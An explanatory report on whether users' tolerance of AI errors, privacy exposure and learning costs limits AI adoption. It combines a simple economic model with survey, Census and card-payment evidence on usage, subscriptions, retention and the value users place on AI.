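# Whether users' tolerance of costs and risks limits how fast AI products are adopted

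## What would it mean for users' tolerance to limit adoption?

Technology adoption is the process by which people and organisations begin to use a new product and keep using it. Economists and sociologists have studied it for products as different as hybrid corn, washing machines and mobile phones, and the same questions now arise for artificial intelligence (AI) products, such as chatbots, assistants that write software, and agents that buy or send things on a user's behalf. Besides paying a subscription fee, users of these products give them private information, spend time learning them, and deal with their mistakes. "Tolerance" here means users' willingness to bear such costs and risks in exchange for what the product does for them, and it varies from user to user. Low tolerance may be holding back the use of AI, or the obstacle may lie elsewhere.

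"Adoption" can also mean several things. Someone who tried a chatbot once last year, someone who uses one every day at work and someone who pays $20 a month for one have all adopted AI in some sense, but counts of the three groups can differ widely. An adoption figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of use it covers.

### The adoption decision

Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, describe the spread of a technology as the sum of many separate decisions, in each of which someone weighs uncertain benefits against uncertain costs. In one of the standard models they review, a person adopts when the value that he or she places on the product exceeds its cost. For an AI product it helps to split that cost into four parts:

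V > p + D + eL + S

Every term is in dollars a month. V is the value of the product to this person, and p is its price. D is how much the person dislikes exposing data to it. The term eL is the expected loss from mistakes, where e is the number of errors a month and L is the average loss from each, including time spent checking answers. S is the effort of learning the product and switching from whatever the person used before, spread over the expected months of use. Together, D, eL and S make up the non-price cost.

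Suppose a casual user values a product at $5 a month, an office worker at $15 and a programmer at $60. Each faces non-price costs of $10 a month: four errors that cost $2 each to fix, $1 for exposed data and $1 for learning. If the product is free, the office worker and the programmer adopt it. At $20 a month, the total cost is $30 and only the programmer adopts it. If the developer then cuts errors from four a month to one, non-price costs fall to $4. The table shows each person's net gain, V minus all costs. A person adopts the product when the net gain is positive.

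| | Free, non-price cost $10 | Free, non-price cost $4 | $20, non-price cost $10 | $20, non-price cost $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user (V = $5) | −$5 | $1 | −$25 | −$19 |
| Office worker (V = $15) | $5 | $11 | −$15 | −$9 |
| Programmer (V = $60) | $50 | $56 | $30 | $36 |

When the product is free, the improvement persuades the casual user to adopt it. At $8 it would persuade the office worker but not the casual user, and at $20 it persuades nobody new. So which cost keeps someone from adopting depends on the person and the price, and the effect of a safer or more private product on adoption depends on how many people are close to the point at which they would adopt it.

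Tolerance is the obstacle for a given person if they would adopt the product once all its drawbacks other than price were removed. The casual user would then take the free product, so those drawbacks are what keep her from adopting it. The office worker would still refuse to pay $20 for something worth $15 to him, so better privacy or accuracy would not lead him to adopt it.

The non-price costs in the inequality can fall because the product improves or because users mind its faults less. Both have the same effect on adoption, but only the second is a change in tolerance. Growth in a chatbot's use does not by itself show whether users have become more relaxed about errors or are encountering fewer of them.

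Learning costs also differ from the others because, as Hall and Khan point out, users bear them mostly at the start and cannot recover them. Effort worth $12 averages $1 a month over a year, but once a user has made that effort, it no longer counts in the decision to continue. An existing user may therefore stay with a product on terms that would put off a newcomer.

Some of a product's harms fall on people other than its user, so the user doesn't weigh them when deciding whether to adopt it. For example, a product might flood other people's inboxes or expose information about a user's friends. Economists call this an external cost, and in an unregulated market it does little to restrain the person or firm that causes it. A product can therefore do a lot of this kind of harm and still spread quickly.

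### Willingness to pay, surplus and elasticity

Government economists often have to put money values on things that nobody sells, such as clean air. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines (EPA, 2024) define the usual terms. Willingness to pay is the most a person would voluntarily pay to obtain an improvement, and willingness to accept is the least the person would take to go without it. For a product, the starting point is life without it when measuring willingness to pay, and life with it when measuring willingness to accept.

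In the example, the programmer is willing to pay $50 for the product as it stands, because its faults take $10 off the $60 it would otherwise be worth to her. For a service that people already use for free, researchers tend to ask how much they would need to be paid to give it up. Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018) asked Facebook users this in *How much is social media worth?*, since it would have made little sense to ask what they would pay for something they already had.

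*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) notes that, in practice, willingness to accept has consistently come out higher than willingness to pay. According to EPA, economists expect the gap to be negligible when the sums are small relative to household wealth and substitutes are available. Someone who can choose among several similar chatbots should fit that description. A translator who has rebuilt her working day around one tool may not, because her income limits what she could pay for it but not what she would demand to give it up. An estimate of what AI is worth to its users therefore depends partly on whether the researcher asked what they would pay for it or what they would accept to give it up.

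Consumer surplus is the value users get beyond what they pay. EPA (2024), in its appendix on economic theory, describes it as the area under the demand curve and above the price, where the demand curve shows how much people would buy at each price. When the example product is free and non-price costs are $10, the office worker gains $5 and the programmer $50, for a surplus of $55. At $20 a month, only the programmer still gains, and the surplus falls to $30. Lower risks can leave people better off without changing any adoption figure. If the developer cuts the non-price costs to $4 at the same $20 price, the programmer's surplus rises to $36, but she is still the only user.

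Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought for a one percent change in price, given here as a positive number. If a 10 percent price cut raises purchases by 5 percent, the elasticity is 0.5 and total spending falls. If the same cut raises purchases by 20 percent, the elasticity is 2 and spending rises. Because both changes are percentages, one can compare the elasticities of products as different as chatbot subscriptions and bread. The measure fails at a price of zero, because a rise from free to $20 can't be expressed as a percentage, so an elasticity estimated among paying customers is a poor guide to how many people a free version would attract.

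### Speed, ceiling and depth

Tolerance could limit how fast people adopt AI, how many ever do, or how much each user does with it. Hall and Khan treat the speed of adoption and its ceiling, the share of possible users at which it levels off, as separate questions. They argue that the choice at any moment is between adopting now and deferring the decision. The casual user who stays away from a free product with $10 of non-price costs may join in two years, once those costs have dropped to $4. In that case, her low tolerance slows adoption without lowering its final level. If the costs never fall below $5, she will never join, and the ceiling stays at two people out of three. The two cases look the same today because in both of them one person does not use the product.

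Uncertainty adds to the delay. Someone who is unsure of a product's benefit, and can't recover the effort of learning to use it, gains something by waiting to see how it turns out. Hall and Khan conclude that people should wait until the benefits somewhat exceed the costs. This argument is weaker for a chatbot that anyone can try in five minutes and cancel at the end of the month, but such a product is also easy to leave. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, observes that people reverse a decision more readily when they have put little into it and the benefits are uncertain, which is a reason not to assume that everyone who takes up AI will keep using it. In another standard model, delay has nothing to do with tolerance, and people adopt late simply because they hear about the product late.

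Adoption can also level off below 100 percent because an older tool remains better for some purposes, not because people fear or distrust the new one. Hall suggests this is why other kinds of motor survived in some specialised factory work after electric motors had taken over nearly all the rest.

Depth of adoption depends on whether the savings outweigh the expected loss for each task. Suppose an assistant makes a serious mistake once in fifty tasks. If a mistake in a routine email costs $1, the expected loss is two cents, and a user who saves 50 cents' worth of time will hand the email over. If a mistake in a tax return costs $2,000, the expected loss is $40, and a saving of $30 is not enough. The same person, with the same attitude to risk, uses the product for emails but not for her taxes, and surveys would count her as an adopter.

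Electronic banking was once used in the same wide but shallow way. Hall and Khan report that in 1995, 70 percent of American households used some form of it, mostly to receive direct deposits, while only a small fraction used newer services such as bill payment. They attribute the difference more to familiarity than to fear. Even so, a count of households would have greatly overstated how much of their banking people had moved to the new systems.

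### Other explanations for low use

Where people use AI little, low tolerance is one possible cause among several, and the others leave somewhat different traces.

Some people may not adopt an AI product because it isn't useful to them. A person with no documents to write and no questions to ask a chatbot would ignore it even if it were free, private and never wrong. Hall stresses that new technologies often have only a small advantage over old ones at first, and that the advantage grows as makers adapt them to more uses. If lack of usefulness is the main obstacle, new capabilities will bring in many more people than better privacy or fewer errors will.

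Organisations may also be slow to change. Besides paying the purchase price, a firm has to train staff, buy related equipment and rearrange work, and Hall considers these costs more important than the price. They overlap with S in the inequality, so the two explanations are not sharply distinct. Still, reorganising takes time even when everyone involved is content with the risks. If employees used AI privately for months before their employer approved it, that would be evidence of slow organisations more than of wary users.

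Supply can also limit adoption. Providers may lack the computing capacity to serve everyone who wants the product, or may not offer it in a given country or language. One would then expect waiting lists, limits on use or rising prices, none of which is consistent with a shortage of willing customers.

Law can also affect adoption. Hall and Khan give environmental rules as an example of regulation that can prohibit a technology or require it. If a legal barrier is limiting adoption, use should change abruptly at a border between otherwise similar places, or on the date a rule takes effect. Law and tolerance are harder to separate when legislators ban a product because voters distrust it. Tolerance then limits adoption through politics, and the ban also applies to people who would gladly have used the product.

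These obstacles can also add up. The office worker who faces a $20 price and $10 of non-price costs will adopt only if the total falls by more than $15, so removing all the non-price costs would not be enough. A trial that removed only his worries about data would show no effect on adoption, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that he had no such worries.

### What people say and what they do

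Researchers can directly observe only the price among the terms on the right-hand side, so they have to infer the others from stated or revealed preferences. Stated preferences are what people say they would choose or pay. In a discrete-choice experiment, for instance, people choose between versions of a product whose features and prices the researcher varies at random, and their choices imply a money value for each feature. Revealed preferences are what people's real purchases, cancellations and other choices imply about their values. Ofwat (2023), the water regulator for England and Wales, considers the hypothetical nature of stated preferences both a strength and a weakness. Researchers can ask about products and changes that do not yet exist, but respondents do not have to live with their answers.

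Haghani and colleagues reviewed the evidence on choice experiments and found several reasons why such answers can be wrong. With no money at stake, people may forget their budget or give the question little thought. Some answer strategically, for example by seeming harder to please than they are when they suspect that a company is testing prices. Others want to look good to the researcher, which matters for a subject like privacy, where concern may sound more responsible than indifference. People also predict poorly how they will feel in unfamiliar situations, and many have never let software run their errands.

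Hypothetical answers often overstate what people would pay for something they want, but they can understate what people would pay to escape something unpleasant, because the unpleasantness is hard to imagine in advance. The size of the bias also varies by field. Many of the studies in the review found bias in total willingness to pay and in the share of people who said they would buy, but not in the rate at which people traded one feature against another. Surveys may therefore be a fair guide to whether users care more about accuracy or privacy, but a poor guide to how many people will adopt a product.

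Studying people's real choices avoids the problem of empty promises, but choices can also mislead. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists conditions under which a choice is a bad guide to a person's real interests. People accept defaults without deciding, so when a phone comes with an assistant switched on, leaving it on is very weak evidence that the user wants it. People misjudge complicated options, which may include products with long data policies, and marketing can sway them. They also learn poorly when feedback is rare, and someone whose data leaks may never trace the harm to its source.

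Beshears and colleagues add a timing problem that is relevant to the effort of learning. Suppose that mastering a tool takes four units of effort and brings six units of benefit a little later, and that a person gives everything in the future half weight. A month ahead, the effort counts as two and the benefit as three, so she plans to learn the tool. When the day comes, the effort counts as four and the benefit still counts as three, so she puts it off again. An observer would mistakenly think she sees no use in the tool.

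A choice is also weak evidence of how much users tolerate when they have no real alternative. V is a comparison with the next best option. If an employer requires an AI system, or a bank closes its telephone line and leaves only a chatbot, going without becomes much worse. A customer who then uses the chatbot has shown only that she prefers it to having no bank. She may mind the errors and the loss of privacy as much as she ever did. Her behaviour is still good evidence of what people will do under those conditions, but it could change quickly if a rival bank brought back telephone service.

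## How widely is AI used, and has growth slowed?

In May 2026, 62 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. In a survey covering the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25 percent of American firms with employees said they had used AI. The share is far higher in other surveys. Nearly all of these figures are still rising, although at work the number of users is growing faster than the amount each user does with AI.

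### Use among people

The 62 percent comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 people. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, counts anyone who says they use generative AI, whether for their job or outside it. The question sets no minimum, so someone who opens a chatbot twice a year can answer yes. Their two companion series report that 45 percent of employed adults use it for work (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*) and 55 percent of all adults under 65 use it outside work (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*).

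| | Aug 2024 | Nov 2024 | Feb 2025 | May 2025 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use, ages 18–64 | 44.6% | 46.3% | 48.0% | 51.9% | 54.5% | 55.9% | 57.9% | 61.8% |
| Use for work, employed adults | 33.3% | 31.0% | 32.7% | 35.1% | 37.4% | 40.7% | 43.4% | 45.2% |

The respondents belong to a commercial online panel, which is not a random sample of Americans. The economists weight the answers to match the population, and *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey also comes close to government figures on measures not used in the weighting, such as earnings. With samples of this size, chance could plausibly explain a difference of less than about two points between two results. The small gains around the end of 2025 are therefore poor evidence of a slowdown.

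Comparisons over longer periods are more reliable. Overall use rose by 7.2 percentage points both between August 2024 and May 2025 and between August 2025 and May 2026. Growth slowed from 16 percent to 13 percent relative to the number of existing users, but rose from 13 percent to 16 percent relative to the number of people not yet using AI. Growth in use at work clearly sped up, from 1.8 points in the first period to 7.8 in the second.

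*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots. The Real-Time Population Survey's figure that month was higher, at 58 percent, mostly because it leaves out people aged 65 and over. They make up between a fifth and a quarter of American adults, and roughly three-quarters of them never use chatbots. Without them, Pew's figure rises to about 57 percent. Pew's earlier results are not strictly comparable, because before 2026 it asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one. Pew also found that 60 percent of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, though many of them will have done so without deciding to use AI.

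Estimates of daily use differ more. In Pew's survey, about a quarter of adults used chatbots daily, which is half of all chatbot users. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a regularly updated collection of surveys, puts daily users at only a quarter of those who use generative AI. One likely reason is that people more readily describe themselves as daily users than report having used a tool on every day of a particular week.

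Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* (2026) is the best evidence of a plateau, and it is mixed. Among people familiar with AI tools, the share using them "often" or "sometimes" stayed just under 60 percent after November 2025. But the "often" share rose from 17 to 24 percent, so the "sometimes" share must have fallen by about as much. The share who never used the tools fell from 26 to 17 percent, mostly because people went from never using them to using them rarely. Ipsos also updated its list of example tools between the two surveys, which may have reminded some people that they were users.

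Edison Research at SSRS (2026) surveyed about 1,000 adults in February and again in May 2026, and weekly use of at least one AI platform rose from 52 to 65 percent, as PPC Land (2026) reported. That rise is too large to be due to chance alone. But the Real-Time Population Survey, with five times the sample, showed a rise of only 4 points over the same months, so 13 points a quarter is not a safe estimate of the real pace.

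Most surveys of workers show that AI use at work is rising. The polling company Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that 50 percent used AI at work, up from 21 percent in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Only 13 percent used it daily. However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists one survey, by Hartley and colleagues, in which use at work recently fell.

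### Use among firms

The main official source on AI use by American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business receives it every twelve weeks. About a tenth reply, based on the response counts in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve.

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, across surveys from December 2025 to May 2026. Use has since grown faster. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists every survey result since November 2025. Averaged over twelve-week periods, which each cover one full rotation of firms, the share was 17.9 percent for the period ending in late January 2026, 18.9 percent for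 mid-April, 20.8 percent for mid-July and 23.3 percent for early October.

Part of the last gain may have come from a change in which firms were surveyed. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, the Bureau picks a new sample of firms every year, and the previous sample ended in late July 2026. But the share using AI also rose among the new firms, from 21.8 to 24.6 percent in ten weeks.

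Large firms use AI most. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison charted the results by firm size. An average of 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the twelve weeks to early October, compared with 21.1 percent of firms with five to nine employees, the lowest average of any size group. AI use seems to have started growing later among very small firms. The Census Bureau found no significant increase among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December and May, when less than a fifth of those with one to four employees used AI. By early October, that smallest group averaged 23.3 percent. Use varies at least as much by industry, and in the spring it ranged from about 14 percent in retail to almost 40 percent in the information sector.

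A change in the survey's wording makes it hard to compare AI use over a longer period. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about use in "any of its business functions", so a furniture maker that uses a chatbot only to draft advertisements would count now but probably would not have before. The reported share of firms using AI rose from 10 percent in September 2025 to 17.3 percent in November, according to Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Since the share rose only about one percentage point over the next three months, nearly all of the earlier jump must have come from the new wording. No single correction would fix the series, because the effect varied by industry. Allen found that reported use rose by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing.

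The change also obscures the most widely noticed sign of a slowdown. Under the old question, as Willison recalls, use among the largest firms appeared to fall from about 14 percent in July 2025 to 12 percent in August. A government shutdown then interrupted the survey, and the Bureau had changed the question by the time it published results again, so it remains unknown whether firms really cut back on AI in production that summer. Under the new question, the average for the largest firms rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to more than 40 percent in October.

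In October 2026, the Bureau changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. The share of firms using AI dipped from 24.6 to 24.2 percent and then rose to 25.0 percent, so the new wording seems to have had little effect on the figures. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that more firms also answered that they did not know. Some of those firms probably use AI.

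### Why the figures for firms differ so much

Other surveys of businesses give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figure with two others. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, almost nine in ten respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI, and payment records show that 56 percent of a sample of US businesses paid for AI in September. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) gives two versions of the Census figure, one that counts each firm once and one that weights firms by their number of employees.

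| Source | Who answered, and when | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | US firms, Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| Bonney and colleagues | The same firms | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Allen, from the Real-Time Population Survey | US workers, Nov 2025 | Workers using generative AI for their job | 41% |
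| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | Firms actively using AI | 69% |
| Allen, from the Survey of Business Uncertainty | US executives, Nov 2025 | Share of the workforce at firms using AI | 78% |
| Benaich, from McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries, May–June 2026 | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI | Nearly 90% |

Allen considers the mix of firms the most important reason for the differences. Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of the workers, and they use AI the most. Counting workers instead of firms should therefore raise the figure, but Bonney and colleagues' weighting raises it only from 18 to 32 percent, less than a quarter of the way to 78 percent. The rest must have other causes, such as who answers and what they count as use. Executives may feel pressure to present their firms as modern,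 and people used to the older Census question may still think the question refers only to substantial uses.

The Census figure also looks too low compared with the survey of workers. If 41 percent of workers use generative AI for their jobs, at least 41 percent must work somewhere that uses AI, yet the employment-weighted Census figure was 32 percent. Either the online survey overstates use at work, or the people who answer the Census survey for their firms overlook some of their colleagues' use. In late 2025, about one in ten of these respondents told the Bureau they did not know whether their firm used AI.

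The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's latest figures, collected from executives in seven countries between May and July 2026, show that firms' use of AI is highest in the US and lowest in Mexico and South Africa. The executives expected those gaps to narrow. However, on net, only 4 percent of firms expected to start using AI in the next three years, and firms in most countries forecast a decline in the use of generative AI.

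### Do firms carry out their plans?

The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months, and *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares their answers with actual use six months later. At first, adoption fell short of expectations. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent over the following six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to TechInformed. Adoption then briefly grew faster than expected, and later expectations were close to actual use. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

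The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that predictions missed actual use by less than two percentage points on average. In the early years, though, only about one firm in twenty used AI in production, so an error of two points would have been large. The question also changed in November 2025 from a narrow kind of use to a broader one, so forecasts made under the old question will look too low beside answers to the new one.

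More recent results suggest that firms have again adopted AI faster than they planned. In the surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, between 20 and 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months. By October and early November, 24 to 25 percent were using it. If many firms had started using AI and then found the errors or security risks worse than they expected, use would more likely have fallen short of these forecasts. But the comparison is weak evidence about firms that never planned to use AI, because managers who already consider it too risky will correctly forecast no use.

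### How much each user does with AI

In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the past week, and it assisted 6.3 percent of all work hours, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Workers estimated that it saved them 2.2 percent of all work hours. The figure for assisted hours is a rough estimate because Bick, Blandin and Deming derive it in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* from how many days people used AI and broad ranges of daily use, such as one to four hours.

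Dividing 6.3 by 39.2 gives about 16 percent of a weekly user's hours, or six and a half hours in a 40-hour week. The same calculation gives roughly 15 percent for late 2024, when AI assisted 4.1 percent of hours. About three-quarters of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from additional users and the rest from heavier use per user. New users may start with light use, which would hide some of the increase among experienced users. Executives use AI less than the typical weekly user, averaging 1.5 hours a week in Yotzov and colleagues' survey.

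AI use is also shallow when measured by task. In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick, Blandin and colleagues asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupations they did, and which they regularly used generative AI for. At least a fifth of workers used AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but most workers who did a task used AI for it in fewer than 3 percent of tasks. The highest share for any task was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. Use is similarly limited within firms. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms that use AI apply it in three or fewer business functions.

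Some of the low figures are in work where privacy and mistakes matter. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), in which economists summarize their own paper, compares actual use with scores that predict how suited each occupation is to AI. The scores imply that 61 percent of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8 percent do. Sensitive records are a plausible explanation, but the survey did not test this, and the paper also mentions that clerical workers may have modest technical skills. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49 percent use AI, about twice the predicted rate. Most of the variation is between people doing similar work, and age, education and sex explain little of it. Workers with at least six months' experience of generative AI use it for more of their tasks, which fits the idea that learning to use it takes a one-time effort. But enthusiasts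 also tend to start early, so experience alone may not be the cause.

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) measured use at home from browsing records rather than people's memories, covering the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Richer and younger households took up ChatGPT faster, and the gaps were still widening at the end of 2024. Usefulness also mattered, since households that had spent more time in 2021 on websites whose functions a chatbot could replace were more likely to adopt one later.

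After adopting ChatGPT, households spent more time on online leisure and no less on productive activities such as education and job searches, although they used ChatGPT mainly for the productive activities. The economists infer that it made those activities roughly twice as efficient. Their estimate implies that leisure browsing more than quadrupled, so the finding that it rose is more believable than the size of the rise. If they are right, hours of use are a poor measure of value, because a chatbot that finishes a task quickly adds little to the total. The data exclude phones and come from households that let a company, Comscore, track their browsing in exchange for incentives such as free software. People who dislike exposing their data would be unlikely to agree to that.

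### Possible causes of the growth

None of these trends isolates a change in tolerance, because between 2024 and 2026 the products also became more capable, employers approved more uses, and people gained practice. Some of the growth may also reflect more people hearing about the products. Pew found that about 70 percent of Americans had heard at least a little about chatbots in August 2024, and about 90 percent in February 2026. Dividing the share who used generative AI in the Real-Time Population Survey by the share who had heard of chatbots gives about 64 percent at both dates. The comparison is rough because the two surveys cover different ages, but the steady ratio is consistent with newly aware people taking up AI at the earlier rate and few of those who had already decided against it changing their minds.

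That source of growth is nearly used up, so further increases will have to come mostly from people who know about chatbots but do not use them. In Pew's survey, 21 percent of non-users said they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year. If all of them did, use would rise by about 10 points, the pace of the past two years. Roughly 70 percent of non-users, or about a third of all adults, said they were unlikely to start.

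## How much will consumers pay?

About 3 percent of American consumers pay for an AI service, although more than half of adults under 65 use one. Most subscribers spend around $20 a month, and many cancel or change provider within a year. Yet economists who asked users how much they would want to be paid to give up AI for a month estimated an average of $124.50. Both findings can be true because free versions are good enough for most people and a minority of users account for nearly all of the value.

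### Evidence from card payments

The most detailed evidence on what people spend comes from the United States. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) analyzed 114 billion credit and debit card transactions by 174 million consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. They used the description attached to each payment to identify purchases from OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Anonymous identifiers let them follow the same person from month to month.

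Four economists used card records from the payments company Fiserv, which pays one of them as an adviser. Many people own several cards, and records from a rarely used card miss most of what its owner buys. The economists therefore counted a person only in months with at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million consumers, according to *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026).

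In April 2026, 2.9 percent of these consumers paid at least one of the four providers, with 2.4 percent paying OpenAI and 0.5 percent paying Anthropic. Nearly all subscribers were on plans that cost $30 a month or less. People earning more than $200,000 a year were only 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning less than $50,000, which implies that probably fewer than 5 percent paid even in the top group. Lack of money is therefore unlikely to be the main reason so few people subscribe. People under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people, so age mattered about as much as income.

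Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) reports that about 3 percent of the bank's households paid for AI by card or bank transfer in early 2026, and that the median paying household spent $20 a month. At PNC Bank the share is about 2 percent, up roughly 155 percent in a year, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. About 25 percent of households in the same PNC data pay for streaming, according to Illingworth's *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (2026). Because many households contain more than one adult, the household shares should be higher than Egan and colleagues' figure for individuals. They are about the same or lower, so the three sources agree only roughly.

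Bank of America found that 7 percent of paying households spent more than $100 a month on AI, which seems at odds with Egan and colleagues' finding that nearly everyone was on a cheap plan. But the bank counted all of a household's AI spending, including second subscriptions and other kinds of AI service besides those from the four main providers.

### How long subscribers stay

OpenAI kept 77 percent of its new paying customers after one month, 65 percent after three months, 55 percent after six and about 45 percent after a year, according to results from Egan and colleagues reported in *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (Kitson, 2026). Anthropic kept about 65 percent after one month and 30 percent after a year, and Google kept just over 20 percent after a year. *Harvard Study* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the same data, Netflix and Spotify kept roughly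 70 percent of their customers for a year.

PNC's economists described AI subscriptions as "getting stickier". This can be reconciled with Egan and colleagues' finding, because PNC was describing a change over time, whereas Egan and colleagues were comparing AI with other subscriptions. The durations are also similar. PNC's average subscription lasts seven months, and on the retention figures above, a new OpenAI customer would pay for about seven of the first twelve months.

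Most cancellations come early. OpenAI loses 23 percent of new customers within a month, but only about 3 percent a month between the sixth and twelfth months. Some who leave early may have subscribed for a single project, and others probably found that the paid version was no better for their purposes or made too many mistakes. Card records don't show why people cancelled, but they do suggest that people who have found a lasting use for a subscription put up with its faults, at least once they have made the effort to learn it.

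The retention rates also overstate how many people stop paying for AI, since a customer who moves from ChatGPT to Claude counts as a loss to OpenAI. Egan and colleagues tracked what share of people who had paid only OpenAI or only Anthropic one month began paying the other company the next. This share rose by about 25 percent when the other company released a better model, and was still 23 percent higher than usual a month later. The share is normally small, so the rise does not mean that a quarter of the rival's customers left. Some of those who joined will also have kept their old subscription.

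The effect can still be large for a small provider. Anthropic released Claude 4.6 in February 2026, and its paying customers tripled between January and April. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* reported record numbers of Claude subscribers that March, based on card data from another 28 million consumers.

*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, however, finds that major launches coincided with growth in the whole category and took little from rivals, based on worldwide app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. The market was growing fast in those years, and many of the people who downloaded the apps were probably new to AI and used it free. Americans who already pay for AI are more likely to know and compare what each provider offers. A launch could therefore attract many new users to AI and also lead some subscribers to switch providers.

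### Sensitivity to price

Egan and colleagues built a model of the choice between having no subscription, one, or several to estimate how consumers would respond to other prices. A person who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude might like AI a lot, or might find that each service makes the other more useful. Following the same people over time helps to separate these explanations. Someone who likes AI a lot should be likely to subscribe to either service throughout the period, while someone who finds the services more useful together should tend to start and cancel them at the same time.

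The economists concluded that people differ greatly in how much they value AI, but much less in which provider they prefer. Someone who values OpenAI's product tends to value Anthropic's as well. As the products have become more capable, a second subscription has become less valuable to people who already have one, and fewer subscribers now pay for two.

According to Kitson, the model implies that a 10 percent price rise would cut demand by 46 percent, an elasticity of 4.6. A provider that raised its price by 10 percent would therefore lose about 41 percent of its revenue. The figure most plausibly describes one company raising its price while its rivals do not, because customers can then switch to a similar product at the old price. It can't describe the whole market over a wide range of prices, because cutting the price from $20 to $8 would then multiply the number of subscribers by 68,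 to nearly twice the number of consumers. The exact number also probably depends heavily on the model's assumptions, since the standard plans have stayed near $20 and there are few price changes to learn from.

High elasticity of this kind means that a provider cannot easily charge users what the product is worth to them, but it is weak evidence of whether people would give up AI if it cost more. Egan and colleagues expect competition to leave consumers with a large share of the benefits, unless one company's models become much better than the rest. Their data end in April 2026, so they do not cover the GPT-6 and Claude 5 models.

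### What users would accept to give up AI

Card payments are a poor measure of the value of a product that most people use free. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) therefore asked American users, 1,491 in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each user saw one sum, which a computer picked at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

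One answer reveals little about one person. Someone who refuses $20 might want $21 or $2,000. But because chance decided who received which offer, the groups should be alike on average, and the share refusing each sum shows how values are spread across all users. The economists fitted a smooth curve, called a logit curve, to these shares. In the version they used, the logarithm of the odds of accepting an offer rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the offer. One can write this as

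odds of accepting $x = (x / m)^b

where m is the median and b sets how quickly people give in as the offer rises. At x = m the odds are one to one, so half of users accept and half refuse. The mean is the area under the curve that shows the share refusing each sum. The economists stopped at $500, which treats everyone who would refuse that offer as if they valued AI at exactly $500 a month.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
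|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18–64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The total is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by twelve months. The medians shown here come from the paper's main table, but its text also gives $2.27 for 2025. In a smaller survey of 502 people in late 2024, the median was 52 cents. By any of these figures, the typical user's valuation has risen several times over, from almost nothing to about half the price of a standard subscription.

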